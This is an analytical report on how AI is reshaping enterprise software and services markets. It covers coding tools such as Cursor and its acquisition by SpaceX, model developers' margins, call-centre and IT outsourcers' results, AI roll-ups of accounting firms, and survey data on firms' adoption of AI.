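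The estimate combines a November 2025 survey of 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies with Menlo's model of the market. To build the model, Menlo sorted sellers into start-ups and incumbents and estimated their revenue from public information and industry reports. Private companies rarely publish revenue, so many of the inputs are estimates.

The estimate's exclusions matter more than its sampling error. It counts only products that customers buy as AI, such as Microsoft Copilot or Agentforce, and excludes AI features inside existing software, such as Intuit's assistant. If a vendor adds AI to its accounting program and raises everyone's price by 10%, none of the increase counts. Incumbents often sell AI this way, so the estimate covers the part of the market where start-ups should do best.

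It is also unclear how much of the $12 billion went to companies that would ordinarily be called start-ups. Companies spent $7.2 billion of the total on general assistants, led by ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. Tully and his co-authors do not say whether they count OpenAI and Anthropic as start-ups. If they do, and the two companies' assistants brought in $5 billion, the other start-ups together earned about $7 billion, the same as the incumbents. The Information has since put OpenAI and Anthropic's share of all AI start-up revenue at 89%. That figure probably includes sales of models as well as applications, but it suggests that these two companies can account for most of the "start-up" revenue in such statistics.

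Menlo has invested in Anthropic and several of the other start-ups it names as winners, and it marks these investments in the text. It has an interest in concluding that new companies are beating old ones, and it decided which companies to put in each group.

I would still expect the direction of the change to survive these objections.

Incumbents' share of the market fell by 27 percentage points, even though their AI revenue rose from roughly $2.9 billion to $7 billion. The $2.9 billion estimate is based on a total market of about $4.6 billion in 2024, calculated from the growth rates that Tully and colleagues give for each category.

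Start-ups had their largest shares in products for finance and operations (91%, though of a small total), sales (78%) and engineering (71%). Incumbents did better in IT and data science, where buyers care more about reliability and connections to existing systems. Start-ups also bypassed incumbents' sales forces. About 27% of spending on AI applications began with employees using a product on their own, compared with 7% for ordinary software. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reached $200 million in revenue before it hired anyone to sell to large companies.

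### Coding tools

Companies spent about $4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025, up from $550 million in 2024. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot came first and had the advantages of an incumbent, because millions of programmers already kept their code on GitHub. Cursor overtook it with a better product. According to Tully and his co-authors, Cursor was earlier to take a whole project into account and edit several files at once. It also let programmers use the best model from any developer as soon as it came out, while Copilot depended on which partners Microsoft chose.

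The model developers then began selling their own coding agents. The table gives the most recent separate revenue figures, which are from different months.

| Tool | Owner | Annualised revenue | Source of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | Roughly $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion, January 2026 | Long-term rights to OpenAI's models, others bought |
| Cursor | SpaceX | About $4 billion, mid-2026 | Mostly bought, some its own |
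| Claude Code | Anthropic | More than $2.5 billion, February 2026 | Its own |
| Codex | OpenAI | No separate figure | Its own |

The Copilot range is based on 4.7 million paying subscribers and an assumed price of $10 to $19 a month each. Au Yeung (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $100 million to $1 billion during 2025. The $4 billion figure is from the research firm Sacra (*Why SpaceX bought Cursor*). Cursor's sales are now part of SpaceX's AI revenue, which also includes Grok and computing leases and reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

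Cursor's growth was expensive. The Information reported that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a product, was minus 23% in the quarter ending in January 2026. Cursor therefore had $123 in direct costs, largely for models, for every $100 it charged. Established software companies typically have gross margins of 75% or more. Cursor's true costs may have been higher, because The Information named it as one of the start-ups that record part of their spending on models as marketing.

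Much of that money went to companies that also competed with Cursor. Anthropic projected a gross margin of 40% for 2025, according to Deep News' *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* (2026), so it expected to spend about $60 running its models for every $100 of sales. We can compare a case in which all of Cursor's $123 went to a developer with this margin with one in which the developer sold the same amount of work through its own tool.

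| Share of the customer's $100 | Cursor, using bought models | Developer's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | –$23 | – |
| Model developer | $49 | $26 |
| Computing suppliers | $74 | $74 |

While Cursor sold at a loss, the developer did better by supplying it than by competing with it, and Cursor's investors were in effect paying part of the programmers' bills. Cursor could not do this forever, and to break even it would have had to charge $123, while the developer could profitably charge anything above $74 for its own tool. Real margins differ, and these figures leave out salaries and the cost of training models. Still, the example shows why a company that buys its main input from a rival might badly want to make that input itself.

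Cursor declared a state of emergency to make training its own model the priority, according to Sacra. In April 2026 it gave SpaceX the right to buy it for $60 billion, in return for access to very large computing centres. SpaceX wanted Cursor's records of how programmers accept, reject and correct AI-written code to train a better coding model, so each company had a complementary asset that the other lacked. SpaceX exercised its right in June and completed the purchase in August, paying entirely in shares, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters.

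Cursor's founders and investors captured a great deal of value even though the product had been losing money on its sales a few months earlier. They received about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue, in shares whose value now depends on SpaceX.

### OpenAI stops supplying Cursor

On August 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop selling models to Cursor, with a proposed end date of November 12, and would not give it access to future models. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts with OpenAI before. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

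OpenAI ended a partnership with Cursor that it had valued in the spring at more than $1 billion a year in revenue, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026), which summarises a report in *Wired*. Cursor's annualised revenue was then about $2.7 billion, so more than a third of what its customers paid would have gone to OpenAI. OpenAI could afford the loss because its total annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, according to 凤凰网's *与马斯克断交，OpenAI失去了一家10亿美元大客户* (2026).

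Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Both figures could be right. Programmers may have moved to other models over the summer, and traffic includes small, cheap requests that Cursor can handle itself. An OpenAI executive similarly answered that the volume of text processed does not measure revenue.

OpenAI's stated reason is plausible, since Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company had violated OpenAI's terms. But IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision also strengthens OpenAI's own product, Codex, and turns access to models into a competitive weapon. Programmers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor if they open their own accounts with OpenAI, which makes them OpenAI's direct customers.

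Anthropic had done something similar in June 2025, when it cut off most of its supply to Windsurf, another coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. In both cases the supplier acted when a rival was buying the tool, and independent start-ups have kept their access. So the more immediate danger for a start-up may be that the threat of a cutoff deters potential buyers, rather than the cutoff itself. Cursor could survive losing OpenAI because it also sold models from other developers.

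### Why software shares fell in early 2026

Investors became much more worried about established software companies in early 2026. On January 30, Anthropic released plug-ins, including one that reviews contracts, for Claude Cowork, its general agent for office work. On February 3, shares of Thomson Reuters fell by about 16% and those of LegalZoom by nearly 20%, and the selling spread to software companies that have little to do with law.

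The plug-ins were probably the trigger more than the underlying cause. Software shares had been falling since the previous autumn, and SAP and ServiceNow had each dropped by about 10% or more on January 29, after reporting their results. The legal plug-in was modest, consisting mainly of written instructions and connections to other programs, and contained nothing like Westlaw, the database of cases and statutes that Thomson Reuters sells. Investors were worried because a model developer had started to sell finished office work and could plainly do the same for other professions.

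A company's share price can fall sharply without any fall in sales, because the price depends on profits expected many years ahead. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5 a share next year and profits to grow by 4% a year indefinitely, and they want a return of 9%. The share is worth $5 divided by 5% (9% minus 4%), or $100. If they lower their growth forecast to 2%, the share is worth $5 divided by 7%, or about $71. That is a fall of 29%, with no change in the profit expected next year.

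Salesforce's results were much steadier than its share price. In February 2026 it reported revenue of $41.5 billion for the year to January, up 10%, and forecast about $46 billion for the following year. Part of the growth came from its purchase of Informatica, a data company. Salesforce was losing about 8% of its revenue a year to departing customers, roughly the same as before. Agentforce was growing quickly, but its annualised revenue of about $800 million was only 2% of the total, too little to have replaced the revenue from many lost seats.

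These figures do not prove investors wrong. Salesforce's financial year ended on January 31, one day after Anthropic released the plug-ins. Business customers also usually sign contracts for one to three years, so they can cut seats only when a contract ends. If half of a vendor's contracts come up for renewal in a year, and a fifth of those customers cut their seats by 30%, revenue falls by only 3%. A vendor otherwise growing by 10% would still grow by about 7%, and could blame the slowdown on the economy. Renewals over two or three years will be a much better test than one year's revenue.

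### Can model developers keep the margin?

Model developers have a strong position in coding, but economists and investors disagree about whether they can earn lasting profits in software generally.

One argument in favour of model developers is that few companies can do what they do. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj make this argument in *Old Moats for New Models* (2025), which starts from Teece's theory, as Hydari and Muzaffar's work does. They expect rivals to learn how to build good models, since neither patents nor secrecy will stop them for long, but they think a few companies will control the other things needed: computing power, the ability to serve models to many users, safety procedures, influence over the tests used to judge models, large amounts of private data, and the improvements that come from watching users. They predicted that a few firms would dominate models and confine newcomers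 to applications, much as Apple and Google do with smartphone apps.

Cursor's history fits this prediction well. It had user data but not enough computing power, and it joined a larger company when it tried to move from applications into models. The market for models is also concentrated. Tully and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of companies' spending on access to models in late 2025.

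A concentrated market can still be unprofitable for its sellers. *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, compares model developers with airlines, which need enormous investment and typically keep only 2% to 4% of revenue as profit. It points out that leading models perform similarly, that customers can compare them on public tests, and that software makes it easy to switch between them. Under these conditions, competing sellers should cut prices until they barely cover the cost of running the models. Higher sales would not make up for such thin margins. If investors put $4 trillion to $8 trillion into AI infrastructure and want it back within five years, a 5% profit margin would require revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year.

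Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect model developers to move into applications and into agents that work like employees, as they already have with Claude Code. After a year with a team, an agent will have built up information about the team's habits, documents and exceptions, much of which would be lost if the team replaced it. Customers could become much more dependent on an agent's developer than they now are on any one model. But in this market the developers compete with companies such as Microsoft and Google, which can bundle AI with programs that businesses already pay for.

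The venture firm Union Square Ventures (USV) expects the value to spread much more widely. USV's *The Rebel Alliance* argues that because agents move between many companies' systems, customers will want to combine the best model, memory, payment and identity services from different suppliers. It therefore rejects what it calls the "Fat Models" thesis, that whoever controls the model can own every layer above it. It cites earlier integrated companies that lost ground to looser groups of specialists, as IBM did to makers of personal computers.

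USV is investing in the specialists, and some of its examples are less encouraging than it suggests. They show that a broad group of specialists can grow without taking profit from the integrated company. USV notes that Android runs on more than 70% of the world's smartphones, but Apple has earned most of the industry's profit with a much smaller share. Amazon's cloud service also stayed very profitable while other companies built large businesses on top of it.

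So far, model developers' margins have improved. According to figures published by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, while the direct cost of its services rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion. This raised its gross margin from 28% to 43%, still far below the 75% of established software companies. OpenAI also spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than its revenue. In the coding example above, the largest payment went to the suppliers of computing, and chipmakers such as Nvidia, with gross margins above 70%, keep much of that payment.

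### Cheaper models and Chinese models

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of using an AI model to reach a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two.

Cursor's costs stayed high even though falling model prices would seem to help companies that buy from model developers, at the developers' expense. Programmers wanted the newest model, not the one that had become 13 times cheaper. Agents also use far more computing than the tools they replaced, because they read whole projects, run tests and correct their own mistakes, and this extra use can cancel out the savings from a lower price.

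Falling prices are also weak evidence about margins, because the cost of running models is falling too. OpenAI's gross margin rose by 14 percentage points in a year when prices fell steeply. The customer's next best choice limits a developer's margin. Suppose a free model that costs $2 to run can do a job, and the best commercial model does it well enough to be worth $10 more to the customer. The commercial developer can charge at most $12. If the free model improves until the difference is worth only $1, the developer can charge at most $3, whatever its own costs.

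Many of the best free alternatives are Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj thought one large company might keep the market open by giving models away, and considered Meta the most likely to do so. By the end of 2025 Meta's models were losing users, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had largely taken over this role. Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-facing AI, and Cursor had built a model of its own on Qwen.

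Tully and colleagues estimated that Chinese models then accounted for only about 1% of large American companies' use of models. The use of Chinese models seems to have spread since. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large companies were adopting them because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work. A vendor that sells to the government may therefore have to pay for an American model even if a Chinese one would do.

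Open models should push prices down most for work where a good enough answer is easy to recognise, such as sorting documents or filling in records. Model developers can probably keep prices higher for longer in coding and other difficult work, where customers will pay for a small improvement. In May 2026 The Information described Anthropic as using its pricing power and its customers as willing to pay.

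### What is left for start-ups

a16z argues that start-ups still have room because a customer's job is usually bigger than any one system of record. Docusign's agent can review a contract, but the negotiation around it involves emails, earlier drafts and another company's lawyers. A general agent can reach many of these programs, but each may describe the same customer differently, and the agent may have no access to information that a supplier or buyer holds. A start-up that does one such job for many customers can also see which of its answers experts corrected and use this to improve.

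a16z's four tests for the best markets are that experts can quickly tell whether the AI was right, the work needs judgement, it happens often, and a start-up can begin with one task and grow into the whole job. Coding passes all four easily, and Cursor also had millions of corrections to learn from, but it still could not make money from models it bought from others. The tests identify work that AI can learn to do well, which is the work model developers want to sell themselves. Legal work also passes, and Anthropic now sells to law firms alongside Harvey.

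Start-ups may be safer in markets that are too small or awkward for a model developer to enter. A developer with tens of billions in revenue gains little from learning how one type of factory investigates defects, an example a16z uses. Such a market might support a profitable company with $100 million in sales, but venture investors usually hope for something larger.

A start-up can also take responsibility for the result, which the company behind a general agent is usually reluctant to do. Norm Ai did this by launching a law firm. The start-up can then charge for finished work instead of software, but it must employ people qualified to check that work and must pay for the mistakes they miss.

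## Customer support, IT outsourcing and accounting

Call-centre companies and IT outsourcers have always sold finished work, but most of them charge for the time people spend on it. They also have fewer complementary assets than banks or law firms. An airline that outsources its helpline still owns the brand, the phone number and the booking records, so when the contract ends it can hire a different contractor or buy an AI agent.

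### Paying by the worker, the hour or the case

Some clients pay the contractor a fixed fee for each worker assigned to them, busy or not. If AI takes over some of the work, the contractor's revenue stays the same until the client can reduce the number of workers, usually at renewal. A client that pays by the hour saves money as soon as the work takes fewer hours. If the client pays for each resolved case, the contractor keeps the saving until the client negotiates a lower price.

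Suppose a contractor has 100 workers who resolve a million cases a year. The workers cost $3 million, and the client pays $3.6 million, or $3.60 a case. If an AI agent then resolves half of the cases at a cost of 40 cents each, the contractor needs only 50 workers.

| Situation | Contractor's revenue | Contractor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $3.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Payment by worker or hour, client buys the agent elsewhere | $1.8 million | $0.3 million |
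| Payment by case, contractor runs the agent, old price | $3.6 million | $1.9 million |
| Payment by case, contractor runs the agent, $1 for each case it resolves | $2.3 million | $0.6 million |

The last row is probably the most realistic for a contractor that runs its own agent. Intercom, a software company that competes with Sierra and Decagon, has charged $0.99 for each case its agent resolves, so clients know roughly what an automated answer should cost. In that row, the contractor's revenue falls by 36% but its profit doesn't fall.

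Payment by case also moves risk to the contractor. Agents take the easy cases first, so the ones left for people tend to be harder. If those take 50% longer, the contractor needs 75 workers instead of 50. It would then make a profit of $450,000 if paid by the hour, but lose $150,000 if paid by the case on the terms in the last row. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as resolved, because a customer who gives up on a chatbot can look much like a satisfied one in the records.

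AI that only helps human workers has a smaller effect. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 support workers who received suggested replies from an AI assistant. The workers resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and new workers improved the most. At that rate, a contractor paid by the hour would lose 13% of its revenue if the number of issues stayed the same.

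### What Klarna replaced

In February 2024 Klarna, the Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents, with equally satisfied customers and 25% fewer repeat enquiries. It expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Outside contractors employed most of the people whose work the assistant replaced, and shares in Teleperformance, the largest call-centre company, fell sharply.

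Klarna's $40 million estimate comes to about $57,000 for each agent replaced. Teleperformance's annual revenue is only about $23,000 per employee, so either Klarna was using unusually expensive workers or its estimate included other benefits.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people to answer customers remotely, with flexible hours, so that anyone who wanted to speak to a person could.

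Klarna kept the assistant and gave it more work, although many headlines treated the change as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Its spending on customer service and operations had still risen, from $42 million to $50 million in the third quarter, while its revenue grew by 26%. AI seems to have slowed the growth of Klarna's costs more than it reduced them. Outsiders can't check the 853 figure, which is an estimate of how many people Klarna would otherwise have needed.

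### Call-centre companies and agent suppliers

The table compares Teleperformance (now called TP) and its American rival Concentrix with Sierra. The margins exclude restructuring and some other costs.

| Company | Latest revenue | Change from a year earlier | Operating margin | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | €4.9 billion, first half of 2026 | –1.7% | 13.6% | Nearly 500,000 |
| Concentrix | $2.45 billion, June to August 2026 | –1.2% | 12.6% | About 450,000 |
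| Sierra | More than $100 million annualised, November 2025 | – | – | A few hundred |

In that table, the two incumbents together have about 200 times Sierra's revenue. Sierra may have grown several-fold since, but a supplier that charges $1 for work that used to cost $3.60 can take many cases from a contractor without earning much revenue.

TP has lost the most revenue in content moderation, which it calls Trust & Safety. TP's *2026 first half results* (2026) attributes this to faster automation and stronger competition. Excluding content moderation, TP's revenue would have grown by 1.7% instead of falling by 1.7%. If content moderation made up a tenth of TP's revenue a year earlier, it has since shrunk by about a third. The main buyers are social media companies, and several of them can build the AI themselves. So much of the saving has probably gone to TP's customers, without any agent-first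 company taking over the contract.

Ordinary customer support, TP's largest business, was still growing by a low single-digit percentage. This is hard to reconcile with predictions that AI agents would quickly replace most call-centre workers. But the figure measures revenue, not headcount, and TP did not say how much of the growth came from work that clients had previously done themselves.

TP's overall margin for the half-year was 13.6%, the same as a year earlier, but the margin in its core services, which include call centres and content moderation, fell from 11.0% to 10.5%. A rise from 29.7% to 33.0% in specialised services, such as interpreting and visa processing, offset this. TP blames wages and exchange rates in Latin America for most of the decline in core services, so AI may not have had much to do with it. The overall margin also excludes €109 million of restructuring costs, which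 would reduce it to 11.3%.

TP is trying to change how it charges. Over 15% of its revenue comes from back-office work and "outcome-based" services, in which clients pay for results such as sales or collected debts. TP also supplies human-checked data to companies that train AI models, and that business is growing at a double-digit rate. ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026) reports that TP had about 1,400 AI projects by the end of September, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and that over 35% of clients used at least one of its AI products. The article says it is still unclear how much they contribute to revenue.

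In November 2026 TP cut its revenue forecast for the year from growth of up to 2% to a fall of 1.5% to 2.5%, and its shares dropped by about 16% in a day, according to ABC Bourse's *TP avertit sur son chiffre d'affaires de 2026, l'action s'effondre* (2026). Revenue had fallen by 1.7% in the first half and 1.2% in the third quarter, so the middle of the new range implies a fall of more than 3% in the fourth. TP kept its margin target of about 14.6%, so its managers may be choosing profit over volume. Earlier in the year, TP (2026) said it was maintaining "strict commercial discipline", which probably means it turned down contracts it thought were priced too low.

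Concentrix also cut its 2026 revenue forecast in June, from $10.04–10.18 billion to $9.93–10.03 billion. It said that clients under financial pressure wanted more automation and offshoring, and were also spending less overall (The Manila Times, 2026). By September the forecast was at most $9.88 billion, according to *Concentrix posts quarterly loss after goodwill charge* (Rich, 2026). Concentrix expects revenue to fall 3% to 5% in the fourth quarter at constant exchange rates.

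Offshoring makes it hard to tell how much of this is due to AI. If a client moves work from a contractor's American call centre, at $30 an hour, to its Philippine one, at $15, the contractor's revenue from that work halves without any automation. StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026) lists faster offshoring alongside cuts in support by some of the largest technology clients. Concentrix (2026) reports that its revenue from technology and consumer electronics companies fell by 6% in the three months to May, while its revenue from banks and insurers grew by 13%. Like the decline in content moderation, this suggests that contractors are most exposed to clients that can build their own AI.

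Concentrix's managers say that more than half of its revenue comes from business lines launched in the past three years, and that these lines are growing by 30% a year. If so, the rest must be shrinking by about 20% a year, since total revenue fell slightly. Some of the new revenue presumably comes from clients that replaced old contracts with new ones. Rich defines the new business more broadly, as work "won and deployed" in the last three years, which could include ordinary call-centre work.

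Concentrix's adjusted operating margin was 12.6% in the third quarter, slightly higher than a year earlier. But the company wrote down the value of its past acquisitions by $1.05 billion, and at the end of September the stock market valued it at only $1.5 billion, about two and a half times the free cash flow it expected to generate in 2026. Part of the low valuation reflects its debts, which were about $4.6 billion in May. Investors had valued Sierra at $10 billion in September 2025, when its revenue was about a hundredth of Concentrix's. Investors evidently expect most of Concentrix's business to disappear or become much less profitable, though its results do not yet show this.

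### IT outsourcers

IT outsourcers build, repair and run software for other companies. They know their clients' old systems well, so replacing an outsourcer is riskier for a client than replacing a call centre. The table shows growth at constant exchange rates.

| Company and period | Revenue | Growth | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), year to March 2025 | $30.2 billion | 4.2% | 24.3% |
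| TCS, year to March 2026 | About $30 billion | About –2% | About 25% |
| Infosys, year to March 2025 | $19.3 billion | 4.2% | 21.1% |
| Infosys, year to March 2026 | About $20 billion | About 3% | About 21% before a one-off charge |
| Accenture, year to August 2025 | $69.7 billion | 7% | 15.6%, adjusted |
| Accenture, September to November 2025 | $18.7 billion | 5% | 17.0%, adjusted |

A large part of TCS's decline came from the winding down of one contract, to build a mobile network for an Indian state telecoms company, so not all of it can be attributed to AI replacing programmers. TCS also reduced its workforce from about 608,000 in March 2025 to 582,000 in December. Its managers blamed that year's layoffs on a mismatch of skills and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason.

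Clients have asked for lower prices, and managers of Indian outsourcers have acknowledged that clients want a share of AI's savings when they renew their contracts. Clients rarely need to demand a lower hourly rate, because a long contract can commit the outsourcer to do the same work with fewer people each year. The outsourcers don't publish what they charge for a given piece of work, so the size of the price cuts is uncertain. Their steady margins suggest that they have so far cut costs about as fast as prices.

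The pressure could become much stronger. *Cognizant Q3 Earnings* (Gandharv, 2026) reports that AI now assists with more than half of software development at Cognizant, another large outsourcer. If each assisted task took 30% less time, the company would need about 15% fewer hours for the same work, and its clients would probably expect to pay less.

IT outsourcers can replace some of the lost hours more easily than call-centre companies can. Most large companies have old systems they would like to modernise and software they have never been able to afford, but they don't want more complaints to handle. Installing AI also gives outsourcers new work. Capgemini, a French outsourcer, raised its forecast for 2026 twice, and its third-quarter revenue grew by 11.7% at constant exchange rates (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *Capgemini Q3 revenue rises 11.7% as AI demand drives second upgrade*).

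Some of that growth came from Capgemini's purchase of WNS rather than from demand for AI. WNS, which runs office processes for other companies, had about $1.3 billion in annual revenue and could account for around five percentage points of the growth. Capgemini's workforce grew by 20% in the year to June, mainly because of WNS, according to *Capgemini lifts 2026 revenue growth view after acquisition-led H1 beat*. The remaining six or seven points of growth still outpaced most of the industry, and some of it may have come at the expense of other outsourcers.

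### Buying accounting firms

Some investors have chosen to buy established service firms and rebuild them, rather than sell AI to such firms or start new ones. As Teece's argument would suggest, buying a firm provides the clients, reputation and licensed staff that a start-up lacks. The new owner can also change how the firm works without first persuading its partners to buy software that reduces their billable hours.

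General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, set aside about $1.5 billion to help found companies that each build AI for one industry, and then to finance those companies' purchases of older firms. One of them, Titan, buys businesses that manage computers for smaller companies. Another, Crescendo, bought a call-centre company called PartnerHero. General Catalyst has said that Titan automated 38% of typical tasks in early trials, but the effect on profit depends on how much paid time those tasks took up.

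Thrive Holdings, which the venture capital firm Thrive Capital launched in 2025, has gone furthest in accounting. It backs Crete Professionals Alliance, which by mid-2025 had bought more than 20 American accounting firms with combined annual revenue above $300 million and planned to spend another $500 million on acquisitions over about two years.

Accounting has a lot of work that AI can do and people can check. An accountant preparing a tax return collects a client's documents, copies figures into tax software, compares them with last year's and looks into anything odd. Crete's software, developed with help from OpenAI, moves data between programs and drafts audit memos. Accountants review the result and still sign the returns and audit opinions, which are the accountability assets in Hydari and Muzaffar's theory.

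The law also limits what investors can buy, because American states generally require licensed accountants to own a majority of any firm that issues audit opinions. Investors therefore usually buy the tax and advisory business and leave the audit practice in a separate firm owned by its accountants. Legal start-ups use a similar two-company structure.

Crete has not published a comparison of its firms' hours, prices and profits before and after it bought them. Its revenue growth can't substitute for that comparison, because revenue rises whenever Crete buys another firm.

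There is better evidence from accountants who adopted AI without being acquired. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants and examined records from small businesses that used AI accounting software. Accountants who used AI reported serving 55% more clients a week than those who did not, and the businesses finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. More capable accountants may have adopted AI sooner, which could explain part of the difference in client numbers. The study suggests that an independent firm can get much of the benefit by buying software, in which case the investors' advantage may be temporary.

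Suppose a firm has revenue of $10 million and profit of $1.5 million, and an investor buys it for six times its profit, or $9 million. Staff cost $7 million, and AI cuts that by 20%. Profit rises to $2.9 million, and at the same multiple the firm is worth $17.4 million. But if rival firms use similar software and fees fall by 10%, profit is only $1.9 million and the firm is worth $11.4 million. Both valuations exclude the cost of the AI.

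The investor could also profit without using AI. Large accounting groups usually sell for a higher multiple of profit than small firms do. If the investor combines 20 such firms and sells the group for ten times its profit, each firm is worth $15 million instead of $9 million, even if productivity stays the same. Private equity firms were buying accounting practices for this reason before language models could read tax forms. A successful sale would therefore be weak evidence that rebuilding a firm around AI works.

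### Model developers enter services

In December 2025 OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, reportedly without paying cash. It agreed to place researchers and engineers inside Thrive Holdings' businesses, starting with accounting and IT services. OpenAI gains if the businesses become more valuable, and it can learn from accountants' corrections. Thrive Capital is a major investor in OpenAI, so Thrive Holdings' choice of OpenAI as a supplier is not much of an endorsement.

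In May 2026 the two leading model developers each set up a service company. Anthropic formed one with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs to install Claude in mid-sized businesses. OpenAI launched its Deployment Company with more than $4 billion from outside investors and agreed to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and other specialists. Private equity firms own hundreds of businesses between them, so the new companies start with a list of likely customers.

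The new companies mainly redesign clients' work around AI rather than take it over, so they compete more directly with Accenture than with TP. Accenture agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 employees to use Claude, so it is both a partner of Anthropic and a competitor of the company Anthropic helped create. Anthropic still needs firms like Accenture because a few hundred engineers can't serve every large company. It should need them less if AI agents learn to do more of the installation.

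### Why wages overstate the market

Investors in agent-first services often describe the market as worth trillions of dollars. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst told TechCrunch in 2025 that services bring in $16 trillion a year worldwide, compared with $1 trillion for software. Foundation Capital, another venture firm, estimated the market at $4.6 trillion by adding what companies spend on outsourced services to the salaries they pay for certain office jobs. Both firms raise money to invest in this market, so they benefit if people believe it is large.

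These totals measure what customers now pay for people's work, and an AI supplier can't expect to collect all of it. In the support example, the client paid $3.6 million for a million cases. An agent resolved half of them at $1 each, so an independent supplier would take in $500,000, or 14% of the original spending. If competition pushed the price close to the agent's cost of 40 cents per case, the supplier would take in a little over $200,000, or about 6%. The supplier would have to pay for models and computing out of that revenue, while the client kept most of the saving.

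Foundation Capital's figure would shrink to about $640 billion a year at 14% and about $260 billion at 6%. These are illustrations, not forecasts, and either would still be a very large market. Lower prices would also lead customers to buy more. At $1 a case, they would have to buy about seven times as much work for AI suppliers to earn what people earn now. Such an increase is easier to imagine for software than for complaints or tax returns.

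## Cross-industry data on how new and old firms use AI

Large American companies are more likely to use AI than small ones, but younger companies have been more likely to use it than older ones of the same size. Most executives say AI has not yet made their companies more productive. The best evidence that AI can raise a company's revenue comes from an experiment on start-ups with a median of four people.

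### Which firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a different group of about 200,000 American employers whether they have recently used AI in any business function. In the survey covering September 21 to October 4, 2026, 24.6% said they had, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages the latest six surveys for each firm size.

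| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

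Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. Until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the rate for the largest firms was around 12%. The question was then broadened, which probably explains much of the increase to around 30% by February 2026. Because of an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since October 19, 2026, so the next figures may not be comparable either. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of businesses answered the survey during the winter of 2025–26.

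Other sources give much higher rates. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, based on spending records from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers may be keener on new technology than most. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% used AI. They note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten.

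Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Bonney and colleagues, found that 57% of them had put it into three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing. It also found that only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of AI.

The Census Bureau does not publish the two-weekly figures by firm age, so the best official evidence is older. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reviews a survey covering 2016 to 2018, when only 3.2% of firms used AI. Larger firms used it more, and among firms of the same size, older ones tended to use it less, perhaps because younger firms had fewer old routines to work around. Follow-up research found that the link with size arose because large firms were more likely to adopt AI, not because AI had made them large. Yotzov and colleagues also find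 more use at larger firms and less at older ones in data from late 2025 and early 2026. An incumbent bank is large, which makes it more likely to adopt AI, but it is also old, which makes it less likely to.

### How AI-native start-ups differ from other start-ups

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far of start-ups with and without AI at their core. It covers nearly 2,900 companies that went through Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains start-ups, between 2020 and 2024, as well as tens of thousands of other American start-ups with venture capital.

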